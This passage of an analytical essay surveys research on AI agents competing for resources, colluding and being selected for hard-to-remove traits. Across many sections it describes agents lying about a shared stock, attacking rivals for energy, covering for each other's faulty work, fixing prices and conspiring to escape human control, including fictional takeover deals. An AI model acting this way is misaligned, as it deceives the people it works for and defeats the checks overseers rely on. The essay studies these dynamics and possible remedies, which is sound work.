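Suppose both sides have a restraint of 0.3 and a grievance of 1, and start with nothing. If each has a reaction of 0.2, the race levels off, because the product of their restraints (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is greater than the product of their reactions (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If each has a reaction of 0.4, the product of their reactions rises to 0.16, which is greater than 0.09, and the race grows without limit.

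| Year | Each side's stock, reaction 0.2 | Each side's stock, reaction 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 191 |

In the first case both stocks level off at 10. Halving the grievances would halve that level, but in the second case removing them entirely would not stop the race if either side already had any arms. A weak reaction from one side can be enough to prevent a runaway race. If one side's reaction is 0.4 and the other's is 0.2, the product is 0.08, just below 0.09, and the stocks level off, though at 70 and 50.

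Richardson said his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. In them, neither side looks ahead, bargains or runs out of money. An AI system might react to a rival within minutes, which suggests a high k (the strength of its reaction to the rival), but its restraint depends heavily on its owner, who decides how many chips it gets.

### What AI systems could compete for

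AI systems would most obviously compete for computing power, because they can't run without it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The leading AI developers do not use most of the world total, although Epoch AI expects their share could grow much larger within a few years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks who uses chips separately from who owns them, since a developer may rent the chips its models run on.

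An AI system could get more chips by persuading its owner to provide them, earning money and renting them, or breaking into someone else's servers. In the first two cases, a person or company can still refuse. Money gives a system more freedom than a fixed allowance of chips because it can also buy software, services and human help. But a bank can freeze an account, and the account usually belongs to the system's owner.

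Energy is harder for an AI system to compete for directly. Electricity is of little use to it without chips, and utilities and data-centre companies arrange the supply. An intruder that takes over a server also gets its electricity. It is therefore mainly companies and states that compete for power stations, and this competition is likely to intensify. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will double their electricity use by 2030.

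AI agents can also compete for resources under a central authority. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes that AI research agents apply for grants from a limited pool of computing power, while a human governs the allocation. An agent that loses out has less computing power, but it doesn't have to guard against the winner using the grant to attack it.

### The race that people are running

Companies and governments are already competing for chips, and this competition could give resources to AI systems that never sought them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the realist view that states try to preserve their relative power. It predicts that a nation's power will depend increasingly on how many advanced chips it has, because AI agents can do the work of skilled employees.

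They also describe how competition could transfer control from people to AI systems. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that let faster AI systems decide, and a military that removed its AI systems would be outmatched. Each handover would save time or money, and eventually people couldn't switch the systems off without wrecking their economy. This could happen even if none of the systems sought power.

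The race could also make governments reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first atomic test. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival project that threatens to dominate them, first by spying and hacking and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

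*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, is self-defeating. Such a race makes sense only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and governments know it. But then a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. If the rival can steal the research, it may keep up without attacking, but the leader loses its lead. Losing control of such a powerful system would be catastrophic, and even if the winner kept control, a few people would gain enormous power over their own country.

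For these reasons, they think the race is a trust dilemma, also called a Stag Hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

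That low threshold depends on a lone racer getting only 2. If it got 9, the threshold would be 50%, and if it got 11, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. In another example from the same paper, holding back requires far more trust. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. It should hold back only if it is at least 90% confident that China will too. This example leaves out the risk of war. If racing carried a 40% chance of disaster in total, 60% confidence would be enough.

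The paper makes a good case that racing is more dangerous than its supporters assume, but whether the race is a trust dilemma depends on how governments judge those dangers. A government that expects to win safely will see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, even if that expectation is wrong.

Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspection because the huge data centres such a project needs are hard to hide, though they accept that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues trust voluntary restraint less, because militaries want the abilities that a pause would forbid. They rely on the threat of sabotage, with inspections to reassure rivals that a data centre is harmless.

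Both papers are about states. One could tell whether AI systems were in a race of their own by seeing whether they kept trying to acquire chips after the governments and companies that owned them had agreed to buy no more.

### A common stock and a king

Laboratory games can show how much AI agents take from a shared resource when they decide for themselves. GovSim, a 2024 simulation, gave every agent equal rights over a resource such as a fishery. Few models could sustain it, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes SovSim, a simulation that adds unequal power. In it, four agents running on the same model draw on a common stock for up to twelve rounds.

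The stock starts at $120. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to a maximum of $120, so the agents can take a total of $60 from a full stock without shrinking it. If less than $12 remains, the stock collapses. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left behind. Taking $3 more therefore raises an agent's payoff for that round by 0.25 but lowers the payoff of each of the other three by 0.75.

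The game had four versions. In the first, all the agents were equal and could take up to $30 each. In the second, one agent was a "boss" that chose last, after seeing what the others took, but had the same limit. In the third, the last agent was a "king" that could take everything left. In the fourth, the king also told the others how large the stock was, and could lie. Each model played each version five times. The table shows how many rounds the stock lasted on average.

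| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 12 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3.0 |
| o3 | 12 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 12 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 12 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
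| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Runs lasting all 12 rounds | 52 of 55 | 36 of 55 | 15 of 55 | 7 of 55 |

Removing the limit caused most of the damage. In the six models studied more closely, the king gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low, though the instructions allowed false figures. Being able to lie gave these kings a larger share without clearly reducing how long the stock lasted. The word "king" doesn't seem to explain the results either, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini behaved much the same when Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels.

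A king that empties the stock at once plays badly, whether it wants a high payoff or a large lead over the others. Suppose the other three agents always take $12 each, leaving $84. If the king takes all $84 in the first round, it gets a payoff of 28 and the others get 4 each. If it instead takes $24 in each of the first eleven rounds and all $84 in the last, it gets 281 in total and the others get 213 each. Waiting increases both its payoff and its lead, which grows from 24 to 68. An early collapse is therefore not evidence of a well-planned bid for relative power.

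As king, GPT-4o mini usually took nearly everything in the first round, even though it answered every test question about sustainable amounts correctly. The kings' greed was therefore not simply a misunderstanding of the rules. The instructions may have encouraged short-sightedness, because they included a formula only for the current month's payoff and no instruction to maximise the total. However, the equal agents had the same formula and nearly always showed restraint.

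Borah also had two people classify 360 samples of the agents' reasoning as showing concern for either the group or the agent's own payoff. Borah included no category for wanting to do better than the others, on the grounds that the agents were not reasoning about that difference. The classification therefore can't show how often that motive appeared.

### Agents that run out of energy

Agents might compete harder if they would die when a resource ran out. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed pairs of agents side by side in a simulated world with little energy left and none to find. The instructions told them that they would die without energy and that they could kill another agent to take its supply, but gave them no goal. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. The other five models, including two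 versions of Claude, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. Adding one sentence that told the agents they were players in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's rate to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's drop as a sign of a genuine survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model was following a familiar story about starvation until the extra sentence prompted a different one.

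Even a real survival instinct would not show a concern for relative power, because an agent that kills for food wants the food. Agents' behaviour once they have plenty is more revealing. In a larger simulation by the same researchers, GPT-4.1 mini agents settled down once they had abundant energy and had reached the limit on reproduction, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Need can't explain every offence, though. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) reports that agents based on some models committed up to 36 ethical transgressions per simulation even when resources were abundant, and agents based on others committed almost none.

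In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small models acted as agents in a simulation. Each used energy for every word or part of a word it generated, and regained energy by answering exam questions, which the simulation treated as jobs. An agent that ran out of energy stopped until another agent donated some. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own energy in one version and the group's energy in the other.

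With selfish goals, the agents almost never donated. With a shared goal, the smaller models repeatedly revived the larger ones, sometimes until they ran out themselves. When there were half as many jobs, agents chose the same job more often and had to split the reward, but the three smallest models still survived all 30 days under selfish goals.

The researchers then let agents spend 10 energy to sabotage a job, so that nobody could earn the 200 to 800 it was worth. Although this was little energy compared with what rivals could lose, only one agent ever did it, four times in total and only under selfish goals. An agent that sabotaged a job also gave up the chance to earn that day, since it could do only one thing a day. In a subtler sign of selfishness, agents with selfish goals more often advised several others to take the same job while choosing a different one themselves.

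### Overuse or a wish to be ahead

Most of this behaviour looks like ordinary overuse, in which each agent takes what suits it and the total is too much. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of five agents that share a server. Each can do its own job better by requesting more computing power, but if the requests add up to too much, the server cuts everyone's allowance. This can happen even if no agent cares how the others are doing.

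Overuse can even look like an arms race. Suppose two agents divide computing power worth 100 in proportion to what each spends on getting it. If both spend 1, each gets half and makes a profit of 49, but either could gain by spending more. At equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own spending, both spend 25. Each still gets half, but its profit is only 25. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) used the same rule for dividing a resource and told Gemini agents to maximise their own profit without considering future rounds. The agents settled at their game's equilibrium, which did not require a wish to outdo the others.

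The clearest evidence of such a wish comes from games that make an agent choose between a higher score and a bigger lead. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), which tested eight models, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score, while Mistral-Small-3.2-24B consistently chose the cooperative option, citing fairness and mutual benefit. Some models can therefore put relative position first even when nobody threatens them. But a game with points and an opponent encourages players to try to win, and an agent renting servers for a customer may not see its task as a contest.

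## Collusion among AI systems against human oversight

AI systems that compete for chips may still share an interest in avoiding human control, because people can retrain or switch off any of them. Realism predicts that distrust would keep such systems from cooperating, but they might instead collude. Collusion is cooperation among AI agents that benefits them or their goals, against the intentions of the people responsible for them. For example, a company might have two agents check each other's code. If each approves the other's bad work, the checks don't protect the company.

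Realism doesn't rule out collusion among AI systems, since a system may have more to fear from its owner than from another company's AI. But to collude, it would have to trust a partner that could gain by betraying it.

### When collusion can last

Suppose two agents check each other's work in every round, and each can cover up the other's mistakes or report them. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both cover up and 1 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round both should report.

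If the agents expect to meet again, the fear of losing a useful partner can hold them back. Let T be the gain from betraying a partner, R the gain from colluding and P the gain from mutual betrayal. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the agent is impatient or if there may be no next round. Suppose each agent covers up until the other reports it, and from then on always reports. Colluding is then worth R + δR + δ<sup>2</sup>R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Betraying is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good if

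δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A reward for reporting that raises T from 5 to 9 raises the threshold to 6/8, or 0.75. An agent with a δ of 0.6 would collude without the reward, because colluding is worth 7.5 and betraying 6.5. With the reward, betraying is worth 10.5, so the agent should report its partner.

Colluding agents also have to notice betrayal quickly. If an agent can betray its partner and collect 5 for two rounds before its partner finds out, the original threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Human cartels face similar problems. Collusion is easiest when a few actors meet repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish cheats, and when the market is hard to enter and regulators monitor it poorly, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026).

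The formula gives the conditions under which collusion can last, but it can't be used to predict whether collusion will begin. An arrangement in which two agents always report each other is also stable, since neither gains by being the only one to cover up. Systems that start out distrusting each other, as realists expect, could stay that way.

### Yudkowsky's argument that advanced AIs would coordinate

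Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI takeover, thinks that very capable systems wouldn't need repeated rounds to cooperate. Suppose there are twenty systems, all much smarter than people, and each does better if they all cooperate than if they all betray one another. Each could work out how the others are likely to reason, and cooperate if it expects enough of them to do the same. The systems would act like FairBot, the program that cooperates once it has proved that its opponent will, but they would rely on good predictions instead of proofs. Yudkowsky thinks it is arrogant for people to assume they could design incentives that would keep any of the twenty from finding a way to cooperate.

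In his view, people could not join the agreement because they can't predict such systems well enough to know which promises to rely on. If they could predict them that well, they wouldn't need to set AI systems against one another, because they could bargain with a single system or build one they knew they could trust.

AI systems would not need similar goals to collude. Suppose A and B each want all the world's chips for different projects, and each thinks it has a 10% chance of getting them while people are in charge. If they removed human control together and then tossed a coin for the chips, each would have a 50% chance. Even if B were much weaker and expected only a 20% chance without human control, it would still gain by helping A. Only systems with exactly opposed goals would have no deal that could benefit both.

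But people can make offers too. If they promised B 30% of the chips for exposing the plan, B should accept, provided it believed them. People may also be able to check what B tells them, even if they can't predict what it will do. If B hands over genuine records of the plot, it doesn't have to be trustworthy. I think this is the main gap in Yudkowsky's argument, but the objection fails if the systems can plan without leaving evidence people could understand.

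### The secret deal in "AI 2027"

The best-known story about AI systems colluding against humans is AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its two endings, the United States and China are close to war when AI-assisted negotiations produce a peace agreement. The real agreement is between the two countries' AI systems, neither of which shares human goals. They create a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits values from both and later kills nearly everyone.

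The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes some of the assumptions and describes the bargaining in more detail. An American system called Agent-4 escapes its developer and allies with Deep-2, the leading Chinese system. They put their chance of taking over the world at 10% and expect to fall behind Elara-3, an American system that is mostly loyal to people. So they offer Elara-3 a deal in which it and the people it serves keep Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, Deep-2 gets half, and Agent-4 gets a quarter. The three design Consensus-1 to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and this private division. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division, but the other two hide it from the governments that host them.

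In this version, a jointly built successor solves A and B's commitment problem by holding everyone to the bargain, much like a value handshake. This requires the three systems to control most of the world's AI chips through Consensus-1 and to be confident of its goals, and even in the story they are not completely sure of them.

These are stories, so they can't show that a deal is likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, found the sequel's sudden treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

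### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can prevent collusion by choosing how to combine AI systems. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he describes an arrangement in which several AI models compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in those plans. People choose among the plans, specialised agents carry them out in small steps, and separate systems monitor the work. None of these systems has to be trustworthy by itself, as long as they don't all deceive people together.

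Drexler lists six conditions that affect how hard that would be:

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The rest can carry on | The plan fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, some opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any two can talk freely | Information passes through limited channels |
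| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared by all | Missing or uneven |

A system that answers one question and keeps no memory of it has no future payoffs to lose, so its discount factor δ is zero and the threat of punishment can't make it collude. If one informer is enough to expose a plot, adding members can greatly increase the risk of exposure. When each member has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plot, the chance of exposure is about 10% with two members and 64% with twenty.

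Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asks what they could do with such systems to protect the world from the stronger ones that would soon follow. Drexler answers that a system can excel at a limited task, such as engineering design or searching for weaknesses in a plan, without being an agent with ambitions of its own. They disagree partly about what advanced AI will be like, with Yudkowsky picturing minds that pursue goals and Drexler a wider range of tools.

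Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. But he hasn't shown that developers will choose the arrangements that work. Many companies want agents that remember previous work, communicate freely and run on the same model, because this is cheap and convenient. When agents belonging to different companies meet in a market, the arrangement may have no designer.

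### Agents that set prices

The simplest experiments use markets. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which rival sellers set prices. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct way to communicate, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

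In the textbook version of this game, the cheapest seller gets all the customers, so undercutting is very tempting. Suppose the wholesale price is 10, there are 120 customers and three sellers all charge 12. Each makes a profit of 80. A seller that charges slightly less makes nearly 240 for one round, but the price war that follows leaves every seller with no profit. The threshold is (240 − 80)/240, or about 0.67. With eight sellers, each colluding seller makes only 30 and the threshold rises to 0.875. Even so, Anthropic's agents colluded in groups of this size, although Anthropic does not report how often they did so or how high the prices went.

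*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested nine model families, which behaved very differently. In games with two sellers, GPT-5 charged more than the competitive price in all 1,500 rounds under one set of instructions and in 99.5% of rounds under a set that stressed competition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 98.9% and 99.9% of rounds, respectively. Llama-3.1 8B, a much smaller model, sold below cost in most of its runs under the competitive instructions. A high price doesn't prove that two sellers are colluding, since a cautious seller might be slow to cut its price.

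Price-fixing is also a doubtful example of AI systems turning against their overseers. Each of Anthropic's agents was assigned to make money, and colluding helped it do so. The collusion would harm customers, but the agents' owners might welcome it until a regulator intervened. These experiments show that agents readily find deals that serve their assigned goals, which is less worrying than abandoning those goals to help each other.

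### Private channels in a team

In other experiments, the agents are supposed to cooperate. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents shared jobs such as transferring hospital patients, assigning software tasks and scheduling meetings. The researchers compared teams that had only a public channel with teams in which two members also had a private one. They measured collusion by whether the pair did better relative to the rest of the team and by whether another AI model judged the pair's conversation to be collusive.

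When the researchers did not tell the pair to collude, its advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, but its score for collusive conversation rose by at least one point, on a scale from 0 to 5, in only two. When they told the pair to maximise its own combined reward, each increase occurred in 15 models.

The 11 models are weaker evidence than they seem. If the private channel had no effect, each model would still have about an even chance of showing some rise, and at least 11 of 19 would do so 32% of the time. At least 15 would do so only 1% of the time, so the result for pairs told to collude is much more convincing. Nakamura and colleagues' example of a conversation without such instructions is also fairly innocent. One agent picks a task that suits it and proposes that the two avoid duplicating work. Two people talking privately might well do slightly better than their colleagues for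 the same reason.

Some of the pairs told to collude planned to favour themselves but then took ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In the hospital task, agents trying to harm the team's results did much more damage when one of them controlled the shared supplies.

Most of the teams used copies of a single model. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of that extra room from the effect of secrecy. Giving the same two agents an extra channel that everyone could read would help distinguish the two effects.

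### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Agents that have begun to collude may continue even after the reason for colluding is removed. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used a game in which two agents check each other's analysis of computer code. An agent may accept its partner's work only after seeing a complete record of it. The records are always too long to send, so the rules require both agents to reject. But agents earn points for judging the work correctly, and accepting usually earns more points than rejecting. Cahyono defines collusion as both agents accepting anyway. Shi and colleagues, who designed the game, had earlier found such collusion in 94% of runs across ten models.

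Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models at the point where both agents had accepted unverified work twice, then resumed each with one thing changed. The experiment had 1,325 runs. The table shows the percentage of later rounds in which both agents accepted unverified work.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the reward continued | 83 | 100 | 100 |
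| Reward stopped, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stopped, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with the violation named | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents' memories wiped, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward started the collusion, since pairs that had never received one never colluded, but the agents' memories kept it going. One Gemini agent noted that strict rule-following had failed in the past and a pragmatic approach had worked, wrote "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and accepted. Cahyono tested each of the three models with one part of the memory removed (the old conversations, the private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts), and collusion continued in eight of the nine cases.

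Once the reward was gone, replacing one agent stopped the pair from colluding, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% or 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. The newcomer always refused. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept unverified work as well. Collusion returned within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, it emerged that quickly in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. All the DeepSeek pairs colluded in both cases.

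Fixing the rule did work. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete records, and planted faulty work to see whether they would read those records. The former colluders accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

The formula describes a different kind of collusion. Here, an agent could earn points by accepting good work whatever its partner did, so it had little reason to betray anyone. The agents also didn't have to trust one another, reason about each other's plans or want to escape control. They had an impossible rule and found a sensible way around it, as people often do at work. But they kept ignoring the rule after the reward had ended, which is more troubling. Cahyono also studied only pairs that had colluded within ten rounds, and pairs that took longer might have stopped colluding more easily.

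### A thousand agents that agree

Large groups of AI agents can come to agree without any reward for doing so. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, who assigned each agent one of two meaningless options. One at a time, the agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody asked them to agree or follow the majority.

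Most of the ten models, from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, tended to pick the more popular option, so a small majority could grow until the whole group agreed. The largest group likely to reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are all old now, and the more capable ones could generally reach agreement in larger groups, so the limit may be higher today.

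This kind of agreement is very different from a conspiracy, because the agents had nothing to gain, nothing to hide and no task to divide. But the experiment weakens one of Drexler's conditions, because having more agents may not offer much protection if they copy the majority. It supports another, since agents that couldn't see the others' choices would have had no majority to follow.

Tests on a few agents may also miss what a larger group would do. City St George's, a university in London, reports a study in which individual Llama agents preferred one of two words, but groups of six or more settled on the other. Ariel Flint, the first author, sees no reason to think such effects would not apply to collusion.

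### Copies of one model and systems from rival developers

Nearly all this evidence concerns agents from a single developer, often copies of a single model. The most serious real case also involved a single developer's agents. About 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without permission during a security test, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August 2026 investigation by the evaluation group METR and figures reported by Notebookcheck.

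Copies of a model tend to make similar choices, so they can act together without agreeing to. Drexler accepts that copies will "collude" in this trivial sense and thinks people should treat their answers as coming from one source. A company that asks three copies of a model to check a fourth gets much less independent advice than it seems to. Still, copies don't always cooperate, as Anthropic's turf war showed.

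Systems from rival developers are a better test of whether AI systems would unite against people, and *Sticky Collusion* provides the best evidence on them. While the reward continued, Cahyono replaced one agent with a new one running on a different company's model. Collusion re-formed within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new. Keeping one agent that had already colluded therefore made collusion more likely to return, even when its new partner ran on a different model.

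How often collusion returned depended strongly on which models were paired. It returned in 27 of 30 runs when a DeepSeek agent joined a GPT-6-Luna or Gemini colluder, but in only 13 of 30 when GPT-6-Luna and Gemini were paired. Some models seem much more likely than others to accept a summary in place of a full record.

However, both agents in every pair earned points in the same way, so the new agent had its own reason to relax the rule. Cahyono didn't test newcomers from other companies after the reward had stopped, and newcomers running on the same model never joined in without the reward. The result shows that a shared incentive can lead different companies' models into the same bad habit, but not that they would help each other at their owners' expense or recognise a common interest as AI systems. Realism is mainly about rivals whose owners want different things, and there is little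 evidence about that case.

### Remedies borrowed from cartel law

Governments have long experience of breaking up groups that benefit from staying silent. One of their best tools is leniency, which spares the first member who confesses from punishment. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion. Later informers got smaller reductions, so every member had a reason to confess before the others did.

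Idowu and colleagues suggest that a platform could offer AI agents the same bargain, with immunity for the first agent to report collusion and less leniency for each later one. They also suggest adding agents whose only job is to inform. Leniency raises T in the formula, as in the example where the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75. Fines lower R instead. If each colluder loses an average of 1 point per round, R falls from 3 to 2 and the threshold is again 0.75. If overseers catch only a tenth of the collusion, the fine has to be 10 points to produce that average loss.

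Idowu and colleagues describe a study in which simple learning programs that set prices for online platforms learned to collude, and a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average almost eliminated the collusion. The language models in *Sticky Collusion* barely responded to an unexplained penalty, and naming the violation had a large effect on only one of the three. A penalty may do little if the agent doesn't connect it with what it did, or if it isn't colluding to earn points.

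Whether leniency works depends even more on what an agent wants. A company confesses because it would rather keep €1.2 billion than protect its competitors. A copy that cares only about a goal it shares with the other copies gains nothing from immunity if confessing defeats that goal. Actual agents have a mixed record as informers. In a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, described by Import AI (2026), some agents challenged cheating that had spread through the group, though no one outside the group had told them to. But Anderson reports no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group behind the Hugging Face break-in.

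Market rules can make collusion harder. In an open auction, the members of a cartel can see immediately when one of them breaks their agreement, and they can bid against it. Sealed bids let a member cheat and win the contract before the others find out. When container shipping companies seemed to be signalling price rises through public announcements, the European Commission made them stop publishing prices they had not committed to. Hiding some prices might have stopped Anthropic's agents from using the public list to match each other's prices, although customers also need to see prices.

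Some agencies rotate their inspectors so that none gets too close to the companies they watch. The results of *Sticky Collusion* suggest that rotating AI checkers would work poorly while the reward for breaking the rule remained, because the old agent's habit makes it easier for the new one to fall into the same pattern. Unlike with human inspectors, people can wipe both agents' memories, though the agents then also forget whatever they had learned about the job.

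Cartel law also assumes that officials can identify the culprit. Idowu and colleagues point out that it is very hard to trace collusion between AI agents to particular parts of a model or moments in its training, or to prove that two agents meant to coordinate. Penalties may also not carry over when a developer releases a slightly changed version of an agent, because nobody has agreed on how much has to change before it counts as a new agent with a clean record.

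Overseers also have to tell collusion from useful teamwork, and rewards for informers could make that harder. Suppose 20 of 1,000 teams of agents are colluding. If informers report 80% of the colluding teams and wrongly accuse 5% of the others, overseers will receive 16 true reports and 49 false ones. A rival developer's system might be the most willing informer, since it has the least reason to protect the accused, but it would also gain the most from a false report.

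## Selection among AI agents as another explanation of power-seeking

Selection can make AI agents powerful and hard to remove even if they don't plot against anyone or fear their rivals. Suppose a company runs two agents that do equally good work. The first is easy to switch off, but the second handles so many daily routines that switching it off would stop the payroll. When the company cuts costs, it drops the first agent and bases its next agents on the second. If many companies do this, agents that are hard to switch off become common, even though no agent tried to survive and no manager intended this.

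In selection, a trait spreads because people or programs keep, copy and imitate the agents that have it. Unlike instrumental convergence, selection doesn't require an agent to work out that survival would help it. Waltz similarly argued that states have to imitate their most successful competitors or fall behind.

### Three conditions for evolution

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) presents the best-known version of this argument. Its premises are that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

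Evolution doesn't need genes or living things. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

1. **Variation:** the members of a population differ from one another.
2. **Heredity:** later members tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. **Differential success:** some variants spread faster than others.

Web browsers meet all three. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and more reliable browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft built its replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

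Hendrycks expects AI agents to vary because users such as banks and armies will want different ones, and because a varied group often makes better decisions than a single system. Developers create heredity when they modify old models, reuse designs and training data, and train new models on the output of earlier ones. Differential success occurs because people copy agents that work well and abandon those that don't.

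### How competition could favour the wrong traits

Companies and militaries would do much of the selecting, because those that refuse to hand decisions to AI systems would fall behind their rivals. In Hendrycks's scenario, people stop checking an agent's work after it goes months without a mistake, and eventually give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire.

Competition also affects the limits that people set. One company may tell its agent never to break the law, while another may tell its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also profit from breaking the law. If breaking a law earns 10 and carries a 20% chance of a fine of 30, the agent gains 4 on average. Competitors that see the profits may then loosen their own agents' limits. A fine above 50 would remove the advantage, so this part of the argument depends on weak law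 enforcement.

Some of the traits that spread would be good, such as accuracy. But an agent that only seems useful can also win customers, and one that gains influence over its users can persuade them to keep it.

Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. The lions don't need to understand why this leaves them with more offspring. Similarly, an AI agent could crowd out its competitors without having any concept of a competitor.

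Animals also help one another, so selection doesn't always produce selfishness. In lecture slides on the same argument, Hendrycks explains why the usual sources of altruism might not protect people. Animals return favours when they expect to meet again, but an advanced AI system might gain nothing from people's favours. Animals also help their relatives. This behaviour can spread if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness of the two animals, exceeds the loss to the helper. Exact copies of an agent have a relatedness of 1, so selection would favour giving up one unit of computing power to provide a copy with three, but not to provide the same amount to a person, whose relatedness to the agent is close to zero. Selection could therefore encourage copies to collude while leaving them indifferent to people.

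This explanation assumes that AI systems no longer need people. Today's agents depend on people for chips, electricity and work, so being helpful is one of the best ways for an agent to spread.

### How fast a trait can spread

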